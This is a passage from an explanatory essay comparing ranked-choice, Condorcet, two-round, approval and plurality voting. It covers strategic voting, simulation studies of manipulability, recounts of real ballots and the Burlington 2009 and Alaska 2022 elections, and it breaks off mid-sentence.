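A Condorcet method would elect D in the hundred-voter electorate, and A's supporters would no longer need to compromise. This depends on voters ranking more than one candidate. If all hundred ranked only their favourite, A would win every head-to-head comparison. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated elections from American survey data and found that incomplete ballots removed much of the Condorcet methods' advantage in electing moderates.

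Counting lower rankings from the start also gives voters a reason to falsify them:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 15 | B | A | C |
| 15 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25, and wins under both ranked-choice voting and any Condorcet method. If A's supporters bury B in last place, C beats B by 70 to 30, while A still beats C by 60 to 40 and B still beats A by 55 to 45. Minimax, a Condorcet method that resolves such cycles by electing the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, then elects A. Ranked-choice voting still eliminates C and elects B.

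Burying is risky, though. If the 15 voters who rank B first and A second retaliate by putting A last, C beats both A and B and wins under every Condorcet method, even though 60 of the 100 voters truly rank C last.

Woodall's 1996 article proves that no Condorcet method can guarantee that ranking a later choice won't harm an earlier one. In a 15-voter version of his example, three voters mark only A, three only B and three only C. Two rank A, C, B, two rank B, A, C and two rank C, B, A. B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 7 to 5. If the method elects A, the three voters who marked only A can make A lose by adding B as a second choice. B then beats C by 8 to 7 and still beats A, so the method must elect B. If the method elects B or C instead, the three voters who marked only that candidate can make their candidate lose in the same way.

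Condorcet methods are also subject to the no-show paradox, and Moulin proved that none of them can always avoid it. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) finds that even a weaker condition, that adding ballots ranking the winner first should not make the winner lose, is incompatible with some combinations of desirable properties in Condorcet methods. Ranked-choice voting meets this condition but, unlike minimax and several other Condorcet methods, is not monotonic.

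Ranked-choice voting cannot be made monotonic without losing another of its properties. Woodall proved that if a method always elects someone from a group of candidates whom a majority ranks above everyone else, it cannot satisfy monotonicity or participation while keeping both guarantees about later choices. He preferred to give up later-no-harm, and recommended a more complicated method of his own that does so in return for five forms of monotonicity. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, argues in *Monotonicity and IRV* that later-no-harm matters far more than monotonicity.

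*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) defends non-monotonicity as a drawback worth accepting so that a minor candidate's supporters can choose between the two major ones. In the 39–35–26 electorate, C's supporters make that choice unless B falls behind C, in which case B's supporters make it. The defence is less convincing when all three candidates have substantial support, as they do here, because a swing of a few votes decides which candidate counts as minor.

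Green-Armytage examines methods that combine the two approaches. One of them, named after Chris Benham, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, one at a time, only until one of those remaining beats all the others. Under this method, burying B fails in the last table. A's supporters can still create a cycle, but they can't reduce B's first choices, so the count eliminates C and B then beats A.

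A centrist with few first choices has less protection. In the hundred-voter electorate, Benham's method elects D if everyone votes sincerely. If C's 22 supporters move D to last place, A beats D by 56 to 44 and no Condorcet winner remains. The count then eliminates D, who has the fewest first choices, and C wins by beating both remaining rivals head-to-head. Minimax would still elect D, because D's only defeat is smaller than the worst defeat of any other candidate.

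## Simulations of how often and how much strategic voting would pay

Strategic voting sometimes helps voters under all four methods. Theory alone does not show how often, so researchers simulate thousands of elections, using surveys, stored ballots or invented voters, and check each one for opportunities to vote strategically. They use two main measures. The first is the share of elections open to coalitional manipulation, in which a group of voters could have elected someone they all prefer to the candidate who wins when everyone votes sincerely. The second is the expected gain from strategic voting, which is the average benefit to a single voter who doesn't know how everyone else will vote.

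### How often a group could change the result

To check an election for coalitional manipulation, a program first finds the sincere winner. For each losing candidate, it then checks whether the voters who prefer that challenger to the winner could elect the challenger while everyone else votes sincerely. Trying every combination of ballots would take far too long, so Green-Armytage wrote a shortcut for each method. Under plurality and approval voting, the program checks whether the challenger wins when everyone in the group votes only for the challenger. In a two-round election, the group must bring about a second round between the challenger and someone the challenger can beat. For ranked-choice voting, the program goes through every order of elimination that ends in the challenger's victory. It also tracks votes the group lends to other candidates, because the challenger cannot use those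 votes until those candidates are eliminated.

In the hundred-voter electorate from the first section, the plurality, two-round and ranked-choice results are all manipulable. Of the hundred voters, 66 prefer D to the plurality winner, 74 prefer D to the two-round winner, and 78 prefer D to the ranked-choice winner. A majority that agrees on a candidate can elect that candidate under any of the four methods, so an election is manipulable whenever the method fails to elect a Condorcet winner. The approval result is not manipulable if everyone sincerely approves their top two. D then has 100 approvals, and even if A's 34 supporters all stopped approving D, D would win with 66 to C's 40.

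Approval voting does much worse in most simulations. Green-Armytage took voters' preferences from 21,474 responses to the American National Election Studies, surveys that ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100, between 1968 and 2008. He treated every set of three to six politicians rated in the same presidential election year as a field of candidates. This produced 931 elections with three candidates and more than 1,500 each with four, five and six. The table gives the share of elections in which a group of voters could have gained by voting strategically.

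| Candidates | Plurality | Two-round | Ranked-choice | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 69.6% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 88.2% |

The order was much the same when Green-Armytage simulated voters who prefer the candidate closest to them on a set of political issues. With four issues and four candidates, a group could manipulate 42.5% of plurality elections, 10.9% of two-round elections, 7.0% of ranked-choice elections and 66.7% of approval elections. But ranked-choice voting has less of an advantage when voters and candidates differ only along a left–right line. With five candidates on a line, the rates were 58.5% for ranked-choice, 57.3% for two-round, 72.7% for plurality and 91.0% for approval voting. Centre squeeze is probably part of the reason. With sixteen issues instead of one,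 the ranked-choice rate fell to 4.5%.

Green-Armytage also measured each tactic separately. In the three-candidate survey elections, compromising alone would have worked in 29% of plurality elections and 2% of two-round and ranked-choice elections. It would have worked in 22% of approval elections, where compromising means approving a challenger whom the voter would not otherwise have approved. Burying, which under approval voting means withdrawing approval from the winner, would have worked in 49.5% of approval elections and in none under the other three methods. Approval voting's vulnerability to strategic voting therefore comes mostly from voters who could have helped their preferred candidate by approving fewer people.

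The tactics also differ in difficulty. Under plurality and approval voting, a group of voters could exploit nearly every opportunity by giving the challenger the best possible mark and the winner the worst. In the survey elections, this worked in only 60% of the manipulable ranked-choice cases and 52% of the two-round ones. Green-Armytage suspects that many of the rest require a push-over strategy.

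Candidates also had fewer reasons to behave strategically under ranked-choice voting than under plurality. In 9.1% of simulated plurality elections with three candidates and four issues, a losing candidate could have got a result they preferred by withdrawing, compared with only 1.5% of ranked-choice and two-round elections. That difference largely disappeared in races with many candidates.

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) extended the comparison to 54 methods, using three-candidate elections from six sources. The largest was the Politbarometer, a German survey whose ratings of politicians between 1977 and 2008 provided 126,637 elections. A group of voters could have manipulated 2.0% of these under ranked-choice voting, 22.5% under plurality and 28.1% under approval voting. The other sources were the American survey, two models based on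 political issues and two models of random rankings. Four of the six sources gave very similar results. The exceptions were the model with a single left–right line and the model that made every ranking equally likely, both of which Green-Armytage and colleagues consider less realistic.

Apart from picking a ballot at random, the methods that tied for the best score in the German data were ranked-choice voting and a hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise holds a ranked-choice count. Condorcet methods are open to burying, but Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that, for most methods, adding a Condorcet check cannot make a safe election manipulable. If the check changes the winner, a majority already preferred the new winner and could have elected them by voting strategically. If the check does not change the winner, a group working for a challenger cannot make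 the challenger a Condorcet winner, because a majority ranks the sincere winner higher and has no reason to change its ballots, so the group would still have to manipulate the ranked-choice count.

Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, also tested many kinds of simulated electorate, along with real experiments, and found ranked-choice voting highly resistant and approval voting particularly manipulable. The evidence that ranked-choice voting is resistant is therefore strong, at least on this measure. How approval voting compares with plurality is less certain, because its rate was twice that of plurality in the American survey but only about a quarter higher in the German one.

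### What the approval figures depend on

To simulate approval voting, researchers have to decide which candidates a sincere voter would approve. Green-Armytage and his colleagues assumed that sincere voters approve every candidate they rate above their average rating of all the candidates. They chose this rule because it is straightforward, and they note that there is no general agreement on what sincere disapproval means.

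The number of candidates that sincere voters are assumed to approve can greatly affect how often approval voting is manipulable. If they approve only their favourite, the approval totals equal the plurality totals, and a group backing a challenger can do no better than approve only that challenger, which has the same effect as voting for the challenger under plurality. An election is then manipulable under approval voting exactly when it is manipulable under plurality. In the American survey, this assumption would cut approval voting's manipulability rate with three candidates from 57.8% to 28.9% without changing any voter's preferences. In the hundred-voter electorate, it has the opposite effect. The election is not manipulable when sincere voters approve two candidates and elect D, but when they approve only one, A wins and 66 voters could elect any of the other three candidates instead.

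Many of the ballots these studies count as strategic are also sincere under the usual definition. One example is an approval ballot that leaves out the voter's second choice to help their first. Supporters of approval voting can therefore reasonably object to calling such voting manipulation.

Approval voting has not done much better so far under other definitions of approval. It was still among the most manipulable methods when researchers used film ratings as voters' preferences and counted three or more stars out of five as approval. Under that rule a voter can end up approving every candidate or none, which is not a very effective way to vote, so voters may have more to gain from changing their ballots.

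The averaging rule also improves approval voting's results on another measure, how often the candidate with the highest total rating wins. In the German data, Green-Armytage and colleagues found that this candidate won 95.4% of the time with sincere approval ballots, compared with 94.5% for ranked-choice voting and 90.3% for plurality. If voters approved only their favourites, approval voting would have the same result as plurality. Green-Armytage and colleagues warn that results based on sincere ballots are harder to trust for methods that often reward strategic voting.

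### Why a ranked-choice winner is hard to dislodge

Green-Armytage proved that if more than a third of voters rank a Condorcet winner first, no group can stop that candidate from winning under ranked-choice or two-round voting. Those voters have no reason to help a challenger, so the candidate keeps more than a third of the votes. A candidate with that share cannot come last among three or more, or third in a first round. The Condorcet winner therefore reaches the final pair and wins.

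In the electorate used earlier to illustrate burying, 45 voters rank A > B > C, 15 rank B > A > C, 15 rank B > C > A, and 25 rank C > B > A. B, the Condorcet winner, has just below a third of first choices and wins under ranked-choice voting, but A's supporters can prevent this with a push-over strategy. If six of them rank C first, C has 31 first choices to B's 30, so B is eliminated instead of C. B's ballots then divide equally between A and C, and A wins by 54 to 46.

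Now suppose four of C's supporters prefer B instead, so that A has 45 first choices, B 34 and C 21. To eliminate B first, A's supporters would have to raise C to at least 35 votes while keeping at least 35 for A. That would take 70 votes, and A and C have only 66 between them.

With more candidates, the winner can be safe with less than a third of first choices. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, the 2025 paper by Durand that introduced the idea, defines a Super Condorcet Winner as a candidate with more than an average share of first choices in every possible subset of the field that includes them. If S is such a subset, containing |S| candidates, and n is the number of voters, the candidate must be the favourite within S of more than

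n / |S|

voters. In a four-candidate election, this means more than a quarter of first choices in the full field, more than a third against any two rivals and more than half against any one. The last condition alone makes the candidate a Condorcet winner.

No group of voters who prefer another candidate X to a Super Condorcet Winner W can elect X by voting strategically. For X to win, W must be eliminated while X is still in the race. Let S be the set of candidates remaining at that stage. The voters who like W best in S prefer W to X, so none of them belongs to the group, and all their ballots still count for W. By definition, there are more than n / |S| of these voters, so W has more votes than the average for S and cannot be in last place and eliminated. The group may be able to change which candidates are in S, but W would still survive because W passes the test in every subset.

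C, the ranked-choice winner in the hundred-voter electorate, fails the test because 22 first choices is below the four-candidate average of 25. D, the only candidate who beats every rival head-to-head, has 18, so this electorate has no Super Condorcet Winner.

Durand looked for such candidates in two large collections of preferences. One came from the ballots of 162 American ranked-choice elections, collected by FairVote, which campaigns for the method. The other came from Netflix users' ratings of 2,243 sets of films. To produce the totals below, Durand broke ties and completed partial rankings at random, several times for each election or set of films.

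| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of rankings | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Not manipulable under ranked-choice voting | 95.87% | 96.30% |

A case with a Super Condorcet Winner is always safe from manipulation, but some cases without one are safe too, so the last row is slightly higher than the one above it. In both collections, at least 98% of the safe cases have a Super Condorcet Winner. An election is manipulable whenever a Condorcet winner loses under ranked-choice voting, so the last row also means that a Condorcet winner lost in at most 4.1% of the Netflix cases and 3.7% of the FairVote ones.

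Neither collection is an ideal sample of sincere political preferences. Film ratings involve no parties or campaigns. The FairVote ballots come from real elections, but some voters may have voted strategically, and the candidates chose to run knowing the election would use ranked-choice voting. Many voters also ranked only a few candidates, so Durand filled in the rest of their rankings at random.

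### How much agreement each method needs

Durand compared methods mathematically using a simple model of an electorate with m candidates. Each voter has a probability θ of holding one particular ranking, the same for everyone, and otherwise holds a ranking drawn completely at random. At θ = 0 all rankings are random, and at θ = 1 all voters agree. In a large electorate, each method has a threshold value of θ below which almost every election is manipulable and above which almost none is.

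The threshold for plurality follows from a comparison of two groups. Let W be the candidate at the top of the shared ranking. W's expected share of first choices is θ + (1 − θ)/m, because W gets all the voters who hold the shared ranking and an equal share of the rest. Half of the voters with random rankings prefer any given challenger to W, which gives the challenger a potential group of (1 − θ)/2. They can elect the challenger if they outnumber W's first-choice voters, that is, if

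(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

In a two-round election, a group of the same size must lift a third candidate, as well as the challenger, above W in the first round, because the challenger cannot beat W in the second. The third candidate already has (1 − θ)/(2m) from voters outside the group. The group must supply the rest of that candidate's votes and all of the challenger's. It has enough votes only if θ is below (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

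For ranked-choice voting, the threshold is zero. Among any k candidates that include W, W's expected share of first choices is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is more than 1/k whenever θ is above zero. In a large enough electorate, even slight agreement therefore almost always makes W a Super Condorcet Winner.

| Candidates | Plurality | Two-round | Ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0 |
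| 5 | 0.231 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.149 | 0 |

With four candidates, a plurality result becomes safe from groups of strategic voters only when a fifth of voters share a ranking, not counting those who agree by chance. Under two-round voting, the threshold is about 6% of voters.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) calculates thresholds for the other standard ranking methods. Minimax and several related Condorcet methods have a threshold of one-seventh (0.143), however many candidates stand. The model therefore predicts that two-round voting is safer than these methods in small fields but loses that advantage at nine candidates. In the Netflix data, it lost the advantage at seven or eight. The manipulation rate for ranked-choice voting in that data stayed below 12% at every field size from three to eleven. For someone who rejects ranked-choice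 voting because extra support can make a winner lose, the result suggests which alternatives are least exposed to manipulation.

The model predicted the order of most methods well in both the Netflix and FairVote collections, although the actual rates were much higher for the films. It cannot cover approval voting because it is built on rankings. It also assumes that one candidate is a little stronger than the rest throughout the electorate, so it leaves out the situation that causes centre squeeze, where a compromise candidate stands between opposing camps. The left–right simulations are a better guide to that situation, and ranked-choice voting does much worse in them.

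When voters' rankings are completely random, ranked-choice voting is no longer safe, but it still does better than the other methods. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated that, in very large electorates, 16.9% of ranked-choice elections are manipulable with three candidates, 34.7% with four, 49.9% with five and 96.2% with fourteen. They proved that under these conditions a ranked-choice election is almost always safe if it has a Super Condorcet Winner and manipulable if it does not. Green-Armytage's earlier simulations with 999 voters gave 16.6%, 34.1% and 48.9% for three, four and five candidates.

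Two-round voting has the same rate as ranked-choice voting with three candidates, but its rate is 100% with four or more. With four evenly matched candidates, W has about 25% of first choices, and 50% of voters prefer a given challenger to W. If 70% of this group vote for the challenger and the rest vote for a third candidate, the challenger gets 35%. The third candidate gets 27.5% (15% from the group and 12.5% from other voters), so W comes third and misses the second round. With three candidates, W has a third of first choices, and the group has just enough votes to bring both rivals level with W, so the result depends on small chance differences.

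### From a group's regret to one voter's incentive

These calculations assume that one group is perfectly organised and that nobody else coordinates. The group knows every ballot, and its members vote exactly as planned, even under ranked-choice voting, where finding a successful plan can be NP-hard. In the push-over example above, between six and nine of A's 45 supporters have to rank C first. Ten would produce a tie in the final, and more than ten would elect C, their last choice. In a large electorate with the same percentages, between 5% and 10% of all voters would have to take part, with no sure way to stop others from joining them.

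Other voters could also respond. According to Green-Armytage, if every group could organise freely, each of the four methods would have a stable result in which the Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins. Voters could reach it by uniting behind that candidate. In the hundred-voter electorate, all four methods could then elect D. Strategic voting may replace a poor sincere winner with a better one, so a high manipulation rate does not show that it would produce worse winners.

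De Panafieu and colleagues' rate measures regret after the result rather than the incentive to vote strategically before it. When choosing, a voter has only an uncertain forecast and one ballot. Many people can therefore regret their votes even though none of them had good reason to vote differently at the time. Conversely, a voter may reasonably abandon a favourite because polls predict a close race that never happens.

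The political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki measured the incentive to vote strategically before the vote, in a study they describe in The Journal of Politics Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*. They used the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys to calculate which ballot would give each voter the highest expected utility under plurality and under ranked-choice voting. A voter's expected gain is the expected utility of that ballot minus that of a sincere one, so it is zero if the sincere ballot is best.

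For the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C, the gain from strategic voting can differ between plurality and ranked-choice voting. In the earlier plurality example, voting for A was worth 0.014 and voting for B 0.056, so the gain from switching to B was 0.042. Under ranked-choice voting, ranking B first helps only if this ballot decides whether A or B meets C in the final, and B would beat C but A would not. If the chance of that were 0.001 and no other close race mattered, the gain would be 0.001 × 6 = 0.006.

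Eggers and Nowacki varied their assumptions about how precise voters' beliefs are and how many other people vote strategically. Voters with less precise beliefs consider a wider range of results around the forecast plausible. The number of strategic voters affects which ties each voter should expect. Earlier work had generally left out voters' uncertainty or assumed that everyone else would vote sincerely.

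When voters had fairly precise beliefs about the likely result and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under ranked-choice voting. The difference grew when beliefs were vaguer and strategic voting was more common. Eggers and Nowacki's main conclusions also held when they allowed the voting method to affect people's preferences or the number of parties.

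When beliefs were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, more voters on average could gain by voting strategically under ranked-choice voting than under plurality, and for some patterns of preference many more could. But the average gain across all voters was much smaller under ranked-choice voting, so the gap must have been even wider among the voters who benefited. For example, if the average gain across all voters is five times as high under plurality but fewer voters benefit, those who do benefit gain on average more than five times as much as those who benefit under ranked-choice voting.

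This finding weakens the claim that ranked-choice voters can safely ignore the polls. A well-informed voter who always ranks candidates sincerely will sometimes give up a small advantage. But opportunities to gain from strategic voting tended to disappear when beliefs were less precise or when other voters were also strategic. The hundred-voter electorate suggests why other voters' strategy has this effect. If five of A's supporters rank D first, D wins, and the other 29 have nothing more to gain by doing the same. Under plurality, each voter who deserts a trailing candidate encourages others to follow.

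Uncertainty also makes compromising less attractive under ranked-choice voting. If the voter thinks A might also beat C, ranking B first could prevent A from winning. A plurality voter needs only a rough idea of which two candidates are ahead.

Eggers and Nowacki compared only plurality and ranked-choice voting, though they say that others could apply their approach to more methods. For two-round voting, the calculation would have to include what voters learn between the rounds and who returns for the second. For approval voting, the result would depend on which ballot counts as sincere, as it does in the coalition studies. The 10–6–0 voter does best by approving both A and B. The expected gain from casting that ballot instead of the sincere one is zero if the two are the same, and 0.056 if the sincere ballot approves only A.

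## Recounts of real and simulated ballots: how often the winner changes

In the hundred-voter electorate, plurality, two-round, ranked-choice and approval voting each elected someone different. To find out how often the rule changes the winner with real voters, researchers take ranked ballots from past elections, or rankings built from surveys, and count them again under other rules. A plurality recount uses only the first choices. A two-round recount takes the two candidates with the most first choices and counts how many ballots rank each above the other. To look for a Condorcet winner, researchers compare every pair of candidates in the same way, usually treating anyone left off a ballot as tied for last place.

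A recount keeps the ballots and the candidates fixed, but both would change if a place changed its voting method. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, acknowledge that voters might have picked someone other than their first choice had they known they would get only one vote. Some candidates might not have stood. Plurality would do better in practice than in a recount of ranked ballots if voters and parties coordinate well, but it could do worse if they unite behind the wrong pair of candidates.

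### Rates of disagreement

Calia and colleagues recounted 521 single-seat elections, of which 452 were political and 69 came from trade unions and similar organisations. The table gives the share of elections in which two counts produced different winners. Rows involving a Condorcet winner leave out the few elections without one.

| | Political | Unions and similar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice and plurality | 6.9% | 20.3% | 8.6% |
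| Ranked-choice and Condorcet | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Plurality and Condorcet | 7.3% | 18.2% | 8.7% |

Ranked-choice voting elected someone other than the plurality winner in about one in twelve elections, and its winner was nearly always the Condorcet winner. The methods disagreed more often in close races. Calia and colleagues suspect that the political elections include more one-sided contests, such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders withdrew.

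One-sided contests lower all these rates. A candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters wins under plurality, two-round and ranked-choice voting and is also the Condorcet winner, so the results can differ only in elections without such a candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American ranked-choice elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. All but one had a Condorcet winner, and ranked-choice voting failed to elect that candidate in two of the 181, or 1.1%. They estimate that at least 100 other American ranked-choice elections had produced a first-round majority. Including those would lower the rate to about 0.7%.

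The same adjustment gives a rough estimate of how often ranked-choice voting changes the plurality winner when no candidate has a first-round majority. If first-round majorities were as common in Calia and colleagues' political elections as in Graham-Squire and McCune's estimate, an overall rate of 6.9% would mean that the winner changed in about 11% of elections without a first-round majority.

Ranked-choice and two-round voting should disagree less often than that. A Condorcet winner wins any second round they reach. So when ranked-choice voting elects the Condorcet winner, a two-round count can elect someone else only if that candidate was third or lower in first choices, in which case plurality would also have elected someone else. In the political elections, ranked-choice voting and plurality elected different candidates 6.9% of the time, and in about 2% the ranked-choice winner was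 not a Condorcet winner. Ranked-choice and two-round counts would therefore disagree in at most 9% of these elections. Each ranked-choice winner who was second in first choices lowers that limit, because they would have reached the second round.

In a 2022 article in *Representation*, McCune and McCune applied seven voting methods, including a two-round count, to more than 200 American elections. They concluded that the choice of method matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. Researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy studied about 2,000 political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland, and likewise found that ranked-choice voting and Condorcet methods pick the same winner in the overwhelming majority of cases. The Institute considers the choice between them of little practical importance.

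These studies overlap considerably. Several share researchers, and much of their American data comes from an archive kept by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting. The ballots come from real elections, so FairVote's ownership of the archive is less of a concern than the repeated use of the same contests. Earlier, separate research reached a similar conclusion, however. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods* reports that Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found strong agreement among ranked-choice, Condorcet and plurality counts of real elections, after two centuries of thought experiments and simulations had suggested the opposite.

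Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* covers 1,128 Scottish elections. They are a harder test because only 13 had a candidate with a majority of first choices. But most of them filled several council seats, and parties often ran more than one candidate. To treat them as single-seat contests, researchers have to choose which candidate from each party to keep, and the Wellesley project tried eight ways of doing so.

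### Short ballots

The methods agree as often as they do partly because some voters rank very few candidates. If everyone ranked only one, every method would elect the plurality winner. In 430 sets of ballots, Calia and colleagues found that 41.8% of voters ranked a single candidate and 26.4% filled every available rank. They expect the methods would disagree more often if fewer voters ranked only one candidate, but they have not proved it.

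*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) counted only the first rank on each ballot, then the first two, and so on. In 293 elections, a quarter of its database, two different candidates won depending on how many ranks were counted. In another 14, three different candidates did. Counting only the first rank is the same as plurality voting, so plurality and ranked-choice voting could have produced different winners in at most about 26% of the elections in the database. The 14 elections with three different winners were all multi-seat Scottish contests in which the plurality winner lost at every other limit.

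Some places limit how many candidates voters can rank. Minneapolis, for example, allows only three, however many are running. Among Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, 95 ended with a winner who had less than half of all the votes cast, because of exhausted ballots. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections where a limit prevented voters from ranking every candidate, compared with 38 of the other 110. In a 2010 contest for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the winner finished with 24.3% of the votes cast.

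### Guessing whom voters would approve

Song (2023), in *What difference does a voting rule make?*, combined 1,022 of the German Politbarometer surveys with 115 local American elections that used ranked ballots. Minimax and STAR picked different winners least often, 0.39% of the time. Under STAR, voters score the candidates, and the winner is whichever of the two highest-scoring candidates more voters prefer. Plurality and approval voting picked different winners most often, 24.41% of the time.

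As in the previous section's simulations, the approval figure of 24.41% depends on an assumption about where voters stop approving. If they approved only their favourites, the figure would be zero. If every voter in a three-candidate race approved two, approval voting would elect the candidate with the fewest last places, which a plurality count ignores. The figure therefore applies only to one cut-off and one collection of preferences, and is not a forecast for real approval elections.

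When ranked ballots are recounted as approval votes, the winner of a close election can depend on the cut-off, the lowest rank that counts as approval. In 2007 the American Psychological Association elected its president by ranked-choice voting, with 13,318 voters and five candidates. James Bray won with 4,126 first choices to 3,929 for his nearest rival. He was also the Condorcet winner, although only 51% of the voters who ranked either of the two preferred him to that rival. Calia and colleagues note that the rival appeared on more ballots, 10,914 to Bray's 10,710. The rival therefore wins if every ranked candidate counts as approved, but Bray wins if only first choices count.

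### How often there is a Condorcet winner

If all rankings were equally likely, about 9% of large electorates choosing among three candidates would have no Condorcet winner, and the share would rise with the number of candidates. In *Three Empirical Analyses of Voting*, Song (2022) argues that real data contradict such random models. Song's later paper found a Condorcet winner in all 115 American elections and all but one of the 1,022 German surveys.

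Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four larger collections while testing a new Condorcet method based on PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages:

| Collection | Elections or polls | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

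Only two of the American elections had no candidate who beat each of the others head-to-head. In the 2021 contest for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Ranked-choice voting eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first declared Resnick the winner, then found an error in their ranked-choice count and gave the seat to Hutchinson.

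In an election without a Condorcet winner, whoever wins would lose a head-to-head contest against some other candidate. Such elections are rare, which answers a common objection to Condorcet methods, that they often have no obvious winner to elect. It also means that the few disagreements between ranked-choice voting and Condorcet methods come almost entirely from elections where a Condorcet winner exists but loses under ranked-choice voting.

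The online polls gave very different results. Anyone can set one up, on any subject, and the polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. With so few ballots, chance has more influence on each head-to-head result, and exact ties are more likely. Ties can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. The trade union elections that Calia and colleagues recounted also had fewer voters than most political elections, and plurality and ranked-choice voting produced different winners about three times as often in them.

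Voting methods can still pick the same winner when there are few voters and many candidates. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) built 7,582 "elections" from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities and universities. In one type, Formula 1 drivers are the candidates, and each race in a season is a voter that ranks them by finishing time. For most of their tests, they reduced the elections to 15 candidates and 30 voters. Most of the resulting elections still had a Condorcet winner, and different rules often picked the same winner, although some of the collections behaved unusually. Races and charts measure something like quality, so their "voters" may agree more than a divided public would.

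### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by ranked-choice voting in March 2009. The main candidates were the incumbent Bob Kiss, a Progressive; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; Kurt Wright, a Republican; and Dan Smith, an independent. Wright led with 2,953 first choices, followed by Kiss with 2,586, Montroll with 2,063 and Smith with 1,306. Once the count had eliminated Smith and the minor candidates, the ballots stood as follows:

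| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll had the fewest first choices of the remaining candidates and was eliminated next. His ballots added 1,332 votes to Kiss's total and 767 to Wright's, and Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064. Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, so he was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated in a centre squeeze. Kiss also wins a two-round count of the same ballots, because he and Wright had the most first choices, but Wright wins a plurality count.

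The approval result depends on how many voters would have approved a second choice. If everyone approved only their favourite of these three, Wright would win. If the same share of voters with a second choice in every group also approved that candidate, Montroll would overtake Wright once the share passed about 31%. Kiss, who actually became mayor, would not win at any share.

Wright was a spoiler, because without him Montroll would have faced Kiss alone and won. Montroll would also have won if 372 of the 1,513 Wright supporters who ranked Montroll second had ranked him first, because that would have put Wright in last place. Those supporters would then have got their second choice instead of their third.

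Extra first-place support could also have made Kiss lose this election. Graham-Squire and McCune consider 750 of Wright's supporters, 300 who ranked Kiss second and 450 who ranked only Wright. If all 750 had ranked Kiss first instead, Wright would have dropped to 2,547 votes, seven behind Montroll, and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. It is hard to imagine 750 people switching this way on purpose, since it would defeat the candidate they had just moved to first place.

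Burlington voters repealed ranked-choice voting in 2010, amid dissatisfaction with the result, and voted in 2021 to bring it back for city council elections. Supporters of the plurality winner and supporters of the Condorcet winner both had grounds for complaint, but they wanted different replacements. The recount showing that Wright would have won under plurality assumes that Kiss's and Montroll's supporters would still have split their votes, even if that meant a Republican mayor. Their two parties would have had a strong reason to prevent this.

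### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held its first ranked-choice election on 16 August 2022, to fill the House seat left vacant by the death of the Republican Don Young. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first-choice votes. Two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, had 58,974 and 53,810. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin, 15,478 went to Peltola and 11,262 had no further choice. Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 votes to 86,044.

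Begich would have beaten Palin by 101,229 to 63,621, because most of Peltola's supporters who ranked a second candidate chose him. He would also have beaten Peltola. Palin's supporters ranked Begich second on 34,078 ballots and Peltola on only 3,659, which makes the head-to-head result 87,888 to 79,458. (Graham-Squire and McCune print 93,052 to 79,558 for this pair, but those totals do not match their own table of ballots. Begich wins on either set of numbers.) The two elections compare as follows:

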